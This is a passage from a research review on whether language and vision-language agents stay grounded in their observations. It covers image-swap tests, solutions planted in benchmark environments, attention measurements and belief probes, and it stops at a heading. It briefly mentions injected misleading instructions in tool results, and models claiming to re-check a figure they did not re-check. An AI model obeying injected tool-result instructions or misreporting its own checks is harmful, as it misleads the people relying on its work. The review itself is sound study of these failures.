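Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, tested whether a model still uses an image after reasoning about it for some time. They gave QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, mathematical questions about diagrams and charts, leaving out the 30.9% that it could answer from the text alone. They recorded a normal response to each question and divided it into eight equal parts. They then removed the image and had the model finish the response from various cut-off points.

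The model scored 43.1% when it could see the image throughout. Removing the image halfway through its reasoning lowered the score only to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered the score by about 20 percentage points. Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and conclude that the later reasoning relies too heavily on the model's own text.

A more benign explanation is that the model had already recorded what it needed from the image. Halfway through a geometry problem, a competent solver has usually written down the necessary angles and lengths and can finish without the diagram. The experiment shows that the second half of the reasoning rarely needed the image, but not that the model would have overlooked the image if it had mattered.

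If forgetting the image greatly reduced these models' accuracy, showing it to them again should help a lot. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), repeating the image at regular intervals improved on ordinary reasoning by only about 1.5%. Sun and colleagues trained models with the image reinserted partway through the reasoning. Their models beat the previous best average on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 points, though part of that gain came from about 200,000 new training examples.

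### Replacing the image

Replacing an image can contradict what the model has already written, whereas removing it cannot. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used replacement in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* to test vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. These models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again" while reasoning, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models then check it.

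The VisualSwap test has two stages. In the first, the model receives an image and a question, and reasons its way to an answer. In the second, the experimenters replace the image with a similar one that has a different answer. They keep the model's reasoning, add a first-person sentence about checking the figure again, and let the model continue writing. In one example, the model correctly solves a geometry problem with an angle of 60°. The new diagram shows 50°, but after its supposed check of the figure, the model continues to use 60°.

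After the swap, the software reprocesses the whole context, so the only traces of the old image are in the text the model has already written. The model could read the correct angle from the new image.

Shi and colleagues made 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics and university subjects. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the important difference every time. The models could also solve most of the replacement problems when given them without any earlier reasoning.

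All 15 open models did worse after the swap. The largest in the study, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 88.8% on the original images and 84.4% on the replacements alone, but only 34.1% after the swap. The swap itself therefore lowered its accuracy by about 50 points. The following table uses the replacement images throughout.

| Model | No earlier reasoning | Image swapped after reasoning | Swapped, then a user asks the model to look again |
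|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The "thinking" versions, which developers train to reason at length before answering, lost more than the "instruct" versions in every family, but the gap varied a lot. After the swap, Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points in its thinking version and 17.9 in its instruct version. OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model, lost only 2.5 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on. Among the Qwen3-VL thinking models, the larger ones lost more than the smallest.

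Most of these errors were repeats of the old answer rather than misreadings of the new image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had solved 675 of the original problems, but it got 447 of those wrong after the swap. Of the 125 problems it had originally got wrong, it got 80 wrong again, and in 72 of those it made exactly the same mistake.

The added sentence might have been an unnatural interruption, so Shi and colleagues also swapped the image at points where the models had themselves written that they would check. Accuracy was about the same or lower. Ten wordings of the added sentence gave similar results. The models often missed even a swap to a completely unrelated image, which Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking noticed in only 35.6% of cases.

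### The effect of earlier reasoning

VisualSwap is one of the few experiments here that vary how much text comes before the change. Shi and colleagues kept only the first part of the model's reasoning, from none of it to all of it, and then swapped the image. On the geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-235B gave these results:

| Share of earlier reasoning kept | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 83.5% |
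| 25% | 58.5% | 80.5% |
| 50% | 39.0% | 77.0% |
| 75% | 27.0% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 22.5% | 63.5% |

The new image is equally informative in every row, but it affects the answer less as the model's own text accumulates, which is the pattern a loss of grounding would produce.

But longer reasoning also contains more false claims about the new image, and the full version already contains an answer. The experiment has no condition with unrelated text of the same length, so it can't separate these effects. The comparison between thinking and instruct models has a similar weakness. A quarter of a thinking model's reasoning may be longer than all of an instruct model's, so thinking models may have had more text to overcome.

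### Asking the model to look again

The last column of the earlier table shows results after a small change to the second stage. Shi and colleagues ended the model's response after its original reasoning and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The context contained the same image and mistaken reasoning, but Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 85.4%, slightly above its accuracy without any earlier reasoning. It also noticed unrelated images 98.3% of the time.

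So the failure seems to depend on whether the model is continuing its own response or answering someone else. The length of the text cannot explain the failure by itself, and neither can the false claims, since they were still there when accuracy recovered.

Accuracy recovered almost completely only when a new turn contained a meaningful request, and even then the 8B instruct model remained about nine points short of full recovery. An empty user message raised the 235B thinking model from 34.1% to only 37.9%, and slightly lowered the score of the 8B thinking model. Without a new turn, a strongly worded notice that the image did not match its records, inserted in the model's own response, raised the 235B model to 47.8%.

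Weak attention to the image partly explains the failure. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image after the swap, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gained 18.2 points and the instruct version gained 7.9. The thinking model recovered a little under half of the points it lost after the swap. Shi and colleagues changed nothing else, so the result is better evidence that weak attention causes the failure than a correlation would be.

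### Why an agent's situation is different

In VisualSwap, the failure occurs while the model is writing without interruption. But an agent stops writing when it requests an action, and the result arrives as a new turn, so its situation is much closer to the condition in which accuracy recovered.

No condition in the study tests a message quite like a screenshot or tool result, which comes in a new turn and has meaningful content but seldom includes a request to re-examine anything. Such a message falls somewhere between the empty message, which had almost no effect, and the user's instruction, which produced almost all of the effect.

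Shi and colleagues also put the new image where the old one had been, at the start of the context and before all the reasoning, whereas an agent's newest screenshot comes after its reasoning and is not presented as the old one. The test closest to an agent's situation used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a closed model. Outsiders cannot insert text in its responses, so Shi and colleagues gave it the new image in a new user message, with an instruction to look again and a summary of its earlier reasoning. It scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% in ordinary use.

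Models may also miss changes because they have not learned to expect them. An image in an ordinary question stays the same while a model is answering, so training on such questions does little to teach a model to watch for changes. A computer-use agent's screen changes after most actions, so an agent trained on such screens might be better at noticing changes, though Shi and colleagues did not test one.

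The result applies most directly to what an agent does between observations. If an agent reasons at length about one screenshot and writes that it has checked a figure, that statement is poor evidence that it did. An early misreading could go uncorrected through several apparent checks. VisualSwap is much weaker evidence that the agent would ignore the next screenshot.

### Solutions planted in the environment

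Experiments with text agents avoid this problem, because the agents receive observations in the usual way. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Leon Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, it was an extra command with help text stating that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

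The researchers recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's context and whether the agent then opened, ran or requested it. The ranges cover the three main models they tested.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

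The last column includes runs in which the agent never found the solution. When agents did find it on Terminal-Bench, they used it only about 46% to 63% of the time. On AppWorld they almost always ignored it. The open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, saw the AppWorld command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

The researchers then took the runs where the agent saw the solution but never used it, and had another model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in 50.0% of these runs, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution but included no plan to use it. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in 96.8% of these runs. The agent did not say that it suspected a trap in any run.

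Lack of ability was not the main reason gpt-oss-120b failed to use the solution. Its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53% when a message at the moment of discovery asked it to reflect on whether anything it had seen could be relevant. When the task told it to run the file, it did so 95% of the time.

These results show that agents neglect the solution, but not that they neglect it more as a run goes on. The researchers did not vary the length of the run, and agents often passed over the solution near the start. When agents did use it in SWE-Bench, they typically did so around step 15 or 18, within the first quarter of the run. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its context made little difference. The agent used the solution in 40% of Terminal-Bench runs without that reasoning and 36% with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

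### Whether training against cheating explains it

An agent might also choose not to use a planted solution because copying it would be cheating. Developers have good reason to discourage such copying, and an agent that refrained for this reason would be responding well to what it observed.

The study does not rule out that some agents didn't use the solution because they thought it was off limits. Its categories for the agents' reasoning included suspicion of a trap and a preference for solving the task independently, but not this belief. An agent that held back for this reason without saying so would count as having ignored the solution or mentioned it without acting. The interventions that increased the solution's use are also ambiguous. An instruction to run the file both directs attention to it and gives permission to use it, and even the request to reflect could suggest that using the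 file is acceptable.

Other results are harder to explain this way. On Terminal-Bench, the agent used the solution about as often when the researchers put it in a file called README.md. An agent has to open a README to find out what is in it, so an objection to cheating would not stop it from looking. Agents may leave a README unopened for other reasons, such as assuming that it contains nothing they need.

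On SWE-Bench, agents were less likely to use a solution they had found if they also had a dedicated tool for editing files. With one version of the surrounding software, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 17.4% of runs without the tool and 11.3% with it. A habit of going straight to a familiar routine could explain this difference better than a rule against cheating, which should not depend on whether the agent has an editor.

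Higher reasoning effort also made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solution once it had found it. On Terminal-Bench, it did so in 18% of such runs at the lowest effort setting and 46% at the highest. If the model had been declining to use the solution on principle, more reasoning should not have increased use so much.

Training against cheating could therefore explain some of the neglect, but probably not all of it. This explanation is most plausible on AppWorld, where the help text described the command so plainly. A cleaner experiment would plant something the agent is clearly free to use, such as a notice that a file it needs has moved.

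### Search results presented as the agent's own

The planted solutions were unexpected, but they did not contradict anything the agent had done. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents judge an observation differently when it reflects badly on their own action. Its benchmark, IBIS, gives the model a question, a search query and Google's results for that query. The model must either open one of the pages or search again.

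Three people independently judged each set of results, and the benchmark includes only cases where all three agreed. In 245 cases the results were irrelevant, so the model should search again. In the other 209, at least one page looked useful.

Each model was tested on every case in two forms. In one, the conversation showed the model making the search and receiving the results. In the other, the same results appeared as reference information from outside. Most models rejected irrelevant results about 15 to 30 percentage points more often when the search was not their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 62.4% of them when they came from outside and 31.4% when it appeared to have made the search. The gap for GPT-4.1 was 39 points.

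The useful pages show what kind of change this was. Models opened them more often when the search was their own, so ownership made them readier to continue in every case. In terms of signal detection, irrelevant results are the signal and searching again is the report. Treating every wrong choice as the other of the two actions gives these values:

| Model | *d′*, own search | *d′*, outside information | *c*, own search | *c*, outside information |
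|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.40 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.13 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.59 | 2.09 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-max | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.31 | 1.03 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could tell relevant results from irrelevant ones equally well in both conditions (its sensitivity, *d′*), but it needed much stronger evidence before giving up on its own search (a stricter criterion, *c*). GPT-4.1 shows nearly the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost some sensitivity. The stricter criterion was the main effect for most of these models. GPT-4o is missing because it opened a page in all 209 useful cases of its own search, so its sensitivity cannot be calculated.

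When a model's choices on an irrelevant set differed between the two conditions, it continued with its own search in 91.9% of cases. Zhang and colleagues could not predict these differences from surface features of the results, such as their length or their overlap with the query. But the conditions differ in format as well as ownership, because one presents the results as a tool result and the other as reference text. A stricter comparison would keep the tool call but attribute it to another agent.

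Errors like these also affect complete runs. In a manual review of GPT-4.1's work on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Zhang and colleagues judged that failing to reject poor results sent the agent down a wrong path in 24.0% of searches and led to a wrong conclusion in 13.5% of sub-tasks. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this kind of decision, which reduced its gap between the two conditions to under two points.

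IBIS shows that a single earlier action can bias how a model reads the next observation. Every decision in the experiment comes straight after the first search, so the bias is present from the start, but it is unknown whether the bias grows with further searches.

### Replacing the task

Models can neglect the task as well as their observations. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took recorded moments from agent runs and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, leaving the history and current observation unchanged. For example, if the original task was to buy a blue product, the new one might ask for a red one. They then measured how often the model still chose the recorded action.

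They ran the same test at intervals while training seven open models to imitate successful runs in ALFWorld, in the online shop WebShop and in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on. Having the model state the task first did not solve the problem. In one case, a model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

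This looks like the persistence in VisualSwap, but here the models neglected a different input. As training progressed, they attended less to the task description and more to the current observation. They kept taking the old action because the observation and the history together made it the obvious next move. A model can therefore stick to an old course of action while relying heavily on its observations.

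In a second test, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, but only 36.7% in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a specific next step and 28.9% when an important choice was still open.

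The first test varies the amount of training and the second varies how clear the situation is, but neither compares early steps with late ones. Someone who saw only the repeated action could easily mistake it for a failure to read the screen.

### Altering tool results early and late

Of these experiments, only the two that remove or swap an image vary how much reasoning comes before the change, and both do so within a single response. The obvious next step would be to apply the replacement test described earlier to tool results at early and late steps of real agent runs, but no published study appears to have done this.

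Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Bridge Evidence*. They recorded an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B as it answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent had read, they restored the run to that step, deleted the document and let the agent continue. They then compared the answer, the next query and the number of searches with the original run. Deleting the typical document changed none of these. But about 36% of the documents helped the agent even though they did not help a model answer the question directly, often because they supplied a name to search for next.

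The method could measure grounding at every step of a run, but the agent here could make at most four searches, too few to show what happens after dozens of steps. Combining the three outcomes would also bias a comparison of early and late steps, because a document that arrives just before the last search has fewer later steps to influence. Deleting it would tend to matter less even if the agent read it just as carefully.

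Studies that inject faults into tool calls have mostly done so near the start of a task. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) altered the agent's first tool call, for instance by changing London to Manchester so that the agent received the result for the wrong city. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) aimed for the middle of each task, but half of its faults occurred by step 3. Timeouts and corrupted results typically came at step 2, and missing tools and changed formats at step 5, so a difference between early and late faults in that study could reflect the type of fault instead of its timing.

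*ToolHazard* (2026), a security study, reports that misleading instructions planted in tool results sway agents more when they appear early in a task. This could mean that later observations have less influence, but an early instruction also has more of the task left to affect. Agents should also disregard such instructions, so doing so doesn't necessarily show that they have lost grounding.

The missing experiment is hard to do well, perhaps partly because runs diverge quickly once something changes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web agent had chosen at its first step and let the agent continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the altered and original runs in only 28% of pairs, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. Comparing whole runs would therefore reveal little about how the agent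 had read any one observation, so an experimenter would have to measure only the next action, as the replacement test does.

The other problem is that an agent's chances of discovering a false result vary. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, a later tool call may reveal that an altered result was false, reveal it only after the agent has acted on it, or never reveal it. An agent that receives a false result at step 5 also has many more chances to discover the error than one that receives it at step 80. If agents recovered less often from late errors, they might just have had less time to find them.

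## Measurements of attention and belief

In the experiments above, researchers changed what a model could see and watched how its behaviour changed. They can also measure a model during a run without intervening, by recording how it divides its attention over the context or by asking it what it takes to be true. Both measurements work at any step, so in principle they could show grounding rising or falling over a run. However, it is hard to know what the results imply about grounding.

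### Attention in search agents

The web-search study by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, provides the most detailed attention figures for agents. It used 150 recorded runs from each of three agents, built on Qwen models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The agents answered questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 research questions with a fixed collection of documents. At the first token of each new piece of reasoning, Zhang and colleagues recorded how much attention the model gave to everything before it.

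On average, the agent's own earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and observations received 25.6%. The rest went mostly to the instructions, the question and the text the model had just begun. But observations made up over 85% of the tokens, which leaves less than 15% for reasoning. The ratio of attention per token is therefore at least

(53.7 / 15) / (25.6 / 85) ≈ 12

This figure is rough because the two sets of numbers come from different runs. The 85% is an average over more models and search tools, measured at the end of each run, while the attention figures cover three agents at every stage. In the dilution formula given earlier, a ratio of 12 corresponds to a score advantage of about 2.5 for the agent's own text.

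Such a ratio is not alarming in itself, because most of a web page is irrelevant to any given question and an agent's reasoning is a much denser source of relevant information.

Attention to an observation also fell sharply with its age. In the most recent turn, the reasoning and the observation each received about 10% of the attention. The observation one turn older received 1.7%, and earlier ones received about 0.7% each. Attention to reasoning also fell for turns before the newest, but it rose again to about 4% for the oldest turns, where the agent had set out its plan.

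These agents therefore gave their newest observation about as much attention as their newest reasoning, and largely stopped attending to observations once they were no longer the newest. The results show no sign that agents neglect the newest observation, but they don't rule out a decline in attention to it over a run. Zhang and colleagues grouped their results by the age of each turn and pooled steps from every stage, so the newest observation could receive less attention at step 30 than at step 6 without this showing in the averages. The runs were also fairly short, averaging 18 to 36 measured steps depending on the agent.

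### Masking old observations

If agents barely attend to old observations, removing them should do little harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by masking all but the five newest observations. The software kept error messages, and the agent could reopen pages it had visited. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with the best of three search tools.

| Model | Full history | Old observations masked | Change (points) | Extra tool calls per question |
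|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% | 58.9% | +10.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 58 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48 |

Masking helped most when a good search tool supplied relevant pages to a moderately capable model. Model size did not determine how much masking helped, since the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models differ only in their training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong models can already filter out irrelevant pages, so masking helps them little and sometimes removes evidence they would have used.

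The evidence of harm to strong models is weak. Tongyi-DeepResearch's loss was nine questions out of 830. The largest loss in the study, 4.8 points for GPT-OSS-120B on the GAIA research questions, was five questions out of 103. The agents' outputs were partly random, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Every agent in the table also searched more when its old observations were masked, and the extra searching could explain much of the improvement. The gains therefore do not prove that old observations had been distracting the weaker models.

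The overall change is also the net result of many individual reversals. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, masking corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled, which implies roughly 145 corrected and 50 spoiled. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two numbers were nearly equal. Runs in which masking spoiled the answer tended to use many more turns and tokens, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to agents searching again and reopening pages. In those runs, the agent apparently still needed some of the old observations, even though average attention to them was low.

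### Good notes or lost grounding

Low attention to old observations may be harmless if the agent has already written down the relevant facts, which is also why the geometry solver no longer needs the diagram. The agent still depends on the observations, but indirectly, through its notes. An agent that has lost grounding would also attend to its own text, but that text would contain its expectations instead of observed facts.

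Low attention to the pages an agent has read is no cause for concern if its notes are accurate and it follows them, so a first step is to check the notes against the pages. A stronger test is to ask the agent for a detail that the notes omit, such as the date of an event when it recorded only the place. A grounded agent should attend to the old page again or reopen it, whereas one that has lost grounding would guess a plausible date from its prior.

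A further test would be to give the agent a new page that contradicts its notes. Having good notes explains why an agent ignores old pages, but not why it would ignore a new one. If the agent became less likely to revise its notes as the run went on, given equally strong evidence, that would be a loss of grounding.

Zhang and colleagues recorded which pages agents reopened, though they did not run these tests. Agents usually reopened either the newest page or the first, and rarely one from the middle of the run. This matches the attention pattern. The agents may have already taken what they needed from the middle pages, or they may have lost track of what those pages contained.

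### Attention to an image during long reasoning

Models that reason about a single image offer a simpler case, because the image stays the same while the text grows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were based on. The reasoning models made more visual errors across five benchmarks. In an analysis of attention, a reasoning model also gave less attention to the image and more to the user's instructions.

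Liu and colleagues studied the effect of length by making a model reason for longer than usual. They calculated the average difference between its internal activations during long and short reasoning, then added a multiple of that difference while the model wrote. Attention to the image fell further when the reasoning was longer. They show this with attention maps and do not measure a rate of decline. Altering the activations could also have changed the model's attention directly, regardless of how long it reasoned.

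Accuracy typically rose with reasoning length at first and then fell, and it peaked at a greater length for mathematics than for perception. Forcing the models to skip reasoning lowered accuracy on both kinds of task.

*Remember-R1* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models' attention to the image declined as they reasoned, and that it declined less when they answered correctly. This doesn't show that the decline caused the errors, because hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, and longer reasoning leaves a smaller share of attention for the image.

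Dilution alone would produce such a decline, so the more informative question is whether the model's preference for the image also weakens. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, separated the two effects in Qwen3.5-4B. They studied four attention heads that are especially good at picking out the relevant part of an image, which they call localization heads. If there are *n*ᵢ image tokens and *n*ₜ text tokens, the image's share of attention, *m*, follows

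log *m* = log σ(Δ + log *n*ᵢ − log *n*ₜ)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Here Δ is the preference for the image, meaning the gap between the typical scores of image and text tokens. If Δ stays constant and the image's share is small, doubling the text halves that share. A graph of log *m* against log *n*ₜ would then have a slope of about −1.

Across 2,144 responses, with a median of about 3,300 tokens of reasoning, the measured slope was −1.09. A tenfold increase in text would therefore cut the image's share by a factor of about 12. Wang, Wu and Wang describe this as close to pure dilution. But the preference Δ also fell, with a slope of −0.43, so an image token's typical weight relative to a text token would drop by about 63% for each tenfold increase in text.

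The formula gives a slope of −1.43 × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the image's share and −1.43 is the sum of −1 for dilution and −0.43 for preference. The slope is close to −1.43 only when the image's share is tiny. A share of about 24% would produce the measured −1.09, which would make the two slopes consistent. This rough calculation attributes about 70% of the decline to dilution and 30% to weakening preference, but it ignores the attention absorbed by the first few tokens of the context.

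Part of the weakening came from the growing distance between the image and the text being written. When Wang, Wu and Wang used only the parts of the calculation that do not encode position, the slope of the preference was −0.24 instead of −0.43, so the content of the text seems to matter too. The remaining attention to the image also became less focused on the relevant region, whose share of it fell from 53% in the first quarter of the reasoning to 40% in the last.

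This is better evidence of a real weakening than a falling attention share alone. However, it comes from one small model reasoning about one image. An agent's newest screenshot arrives near the end of the context, so the distance to the relevant image resets to almost zero at each step, although the accumulated text can still dilute attention to it.

### Whether attention shows what a model uses

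It is unclear whether falling attention matters, because researchers have long disagreed about how far attention weights explain a model's output. The weight on a token determines how much of that token's internal representation the model copies forward, but the representation may contain little that affects the answer. The model can also use a page indirectly. When it writes a note about the page, the note's representation takes in information from the page, and the model may later use that information by attending to the note.

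In the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues studied, only one layer in four computes ordinary attention weights by comparing the current token with every earlier token. The other layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. That state may carry information from observations that the attention figures don't include.

Averages over many heads can also hide the few that matter most. Wang, Wu and Wang disabled the four localization heads in Qwen3.5-4B and tested the model on 1,396 questions about small details in images. Accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 73.5% when they disabled four random heads from the same layers and 74.1% for the intact model. The model therefore needs these heads to answer well, which measuring their attention weights could not establish. The same heads also lost their preference for the image faster than the average over all 128 ordinary attention heads, which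 had a slope of −0.15.

The result also depends on when attention is measured. Wang, Wu and Wang compared attention to the relevant object with attention to an equally large patch of background. When the model was stating a fact about the object, the object received about 75% of the combined attention. When the model gave its final answer, the object received 50%, no more than chance, because the answer followed from facts already in the text. An experimenter who measured attention only at the final answer would conclude that the model was ignoring the image. Zhang and colleagues measured attention at the first token of each piece of reasoning, before the agent had stated any new fact, so they may have underestimated how much it used its observations.

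If low attention to the image causes errors, restoring it should prevent some of them. Wang, Wu and Wang raised the scores of image tokens in the four heads by just enough to offset the growth of the text. Accuracy was 74.2% with the change and 74.1% without it (95% interval for the difference, −1.8 to +2.0 points). They conclude that a model needs to attend to the right part of the image, and that more attention to the image as a whole does not help.

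This seems to conflict with the finding by Shi and colleagues that doubling attention to a swapped image recovered much of the lost accuracy. But in that experiment the new image contradicted what the model had written, so the model had to look at the image again to answer correctly. In ordinary reasoning, the model may already have written down what it needed. More attention to the image would then help mainly when the text is wrong or incomplete. However, the two experiments also changed attention in different ways.

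Wang, Wu and Wang found some further evidence by training the localization heads to attend to an object whenever the model's reasoning stated a fact about it. When they added this to supervised training, the model scored 1.8 points higher after reinforcement learning than an otherwise identical model (95% interval 0.5 to 2.9). Continuing the attention training during reinforcement learning added a further 0.9 points over a matched control, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

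Chen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for keeping its attention to the image high until the end of its reasoning. They combined this with two other visual rewards and a reward for correct answers. Leaving out the attention reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on all seven benchmarks, by 0.1 to 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues treat attention only as a proxy for reliance on the image, and training on a proxy can make it less reliable. A model could learn to attend to the image without using it, so a high attention share would be weaker evidence of grounding after such training than before.

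### Asking an agent what it believes

Measurements of belief fit the definition of grounding more closely than measurements of attention, because they concern what the model has concluded rather than where it looked. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term observational neglect, stopped agents partway through ALFWorld's household tasks and added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token to see how strongly it leaned toward each answer.

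Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history contains, so Wang and colleagues also asked each question with no history and subtracted the result. With ℓ for a token's score, *h* for the history and ∅ for an empty one, the corrected belief is

*β* = [ℓ_yes(*h*) − ℓ_no(*h*)] − [ℓ_yes(∅) − ℓ_no(∅)]

They then reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means that the belief leans toward the truth.

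The correction can also remove a real expectation. Suppose the model favours "yes" by 1.5 with no history and by 0.5 with the agent's history. The corrected belief is −1.0, which counts as a lean toward "no", although the model would still answer "yes". The corrected value therefore measures how far the history shifted the model's preference between the two answers.

To check the probe, Wang and colleagues compared it with the agent's next written thought in 100 sampled cases. The probe matched 96% of thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes". These results support using the probe to measure what the agent will say next.

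For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of observational neglect from agents that had learned by imitation or reinforcement learning. They probed each agent before its last action, after the action but before the observation, and after the observation. Before the action, the agents had no strong belief either way. After choosing the action, they leaned strongly toward the wrong answer. The observation moved them slightly toward the truth, but on average they still leaned the wrong way. The researchers call this belief inertia.

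The last of these results follows partly from how the cases were selected. Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation, and the probe usually agrees with the agent's reasoning, so correct final beliefs would have been surprising. The more informative result is that the wrong belief appeared as soon as the agent had chosen its action. But the experiment doesn't show that this expectation caused the neglect, because it includes no comparison with cases where agents used the observation properly. Agents may often form equally strong wrong expectations and then correct them easily.

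Wang and colleagues also added a description of the environment's true state to the history, after the observation. The agents then had correct beliefs on average and completed more of the tasks. Lack of skill was therefore not the main reason for failure in these cases.

This result also shows that the agents could still revise their expectations, since they accepted an added description that contradicted what they expected. The description may have worked because it stated the relevant fact more directly than the observation did, or because it contained more information. A further experiment could repeat the original observation word for word to show whether the agents needed a clearer statement or only needed to see the observation again.

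### The Estimate-Verify-Update method

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. The agent keeps a short written description of the world in place of its full history of observations. After each action, it estimates what should have happened, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites the description. Writing out the expectation is supposed to make any mismatch harder to overlook.

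The table shows success rates on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, VirtualHome (a household simulator) and ScienceWorld (simulated experiments). For the first row, the developers only changed the prompt of an agent that reasons before each action. For the others, they trained a small model to use the method.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
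| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains for DeepSeek V3.2 are one to five tasks on each benchmark, so they could be due to chance. The gains for the small trained models are much larger, especially on ScienceWorld.

Replacing the history with a summary may explain much of that improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested MEM1, which summarizes the history but has no separate step for checking expectations. It scored 64.9% on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 70.8% for Estimate-Verify-Update. The 70.8% matches the result for the Qwen2.5-3B model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 52.8% without either method. If MEM1 used the same model, summarizing alone would account for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining six points are about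 nine tasks out of 161, which is within sampling error.

The extra reasoning does not seem to explain the benefit of Estimate-Verify-Update. When Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek V3.2 to reflect several times before acting in ALFWorld, it used slightly more reasoning tokens than with Estimate-Verify-Update but succeeded on fewer tasks (46.3% versus 49.8%). It also scored slightly lower than with ordinary reasoning, though all these differences are small.

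There is also a problem with the "estimate" step. Wang and colleagues describe it as a prediction that the agent makes before processing the new observation, and they argue that this is what distinguishes their method from ordinary reflection. But their formula for the estimate is

*E*ₜ ~ π(· | *B*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where π is the model, *B*ₜ₋₁ the previous description, *a*ₜ₋₁ the last action and *o*ₜ the new observation. The model can therefore see the result before it writes what it expected. Their ALFWorld prompt works the same way, asking the agent in a single step what it expected to see and what it actually saw.

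An agent that already knows the result can adjust its stated expectation to match, which would hide the mismatch the method is supposed to reveal. Another result suggests that the observation influences the estimate. Wang and colleagues probed the agent after each stage and found that its belief had moved toward the truth after the estimate and before the comparison. A real prediction based on the same mistaken expectation would have no obvious reason to improve the belief. Having the agent write its prediction when it chooses the action, before the environment responds, would avoid the problem.

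### Belief inertia and the length of a run

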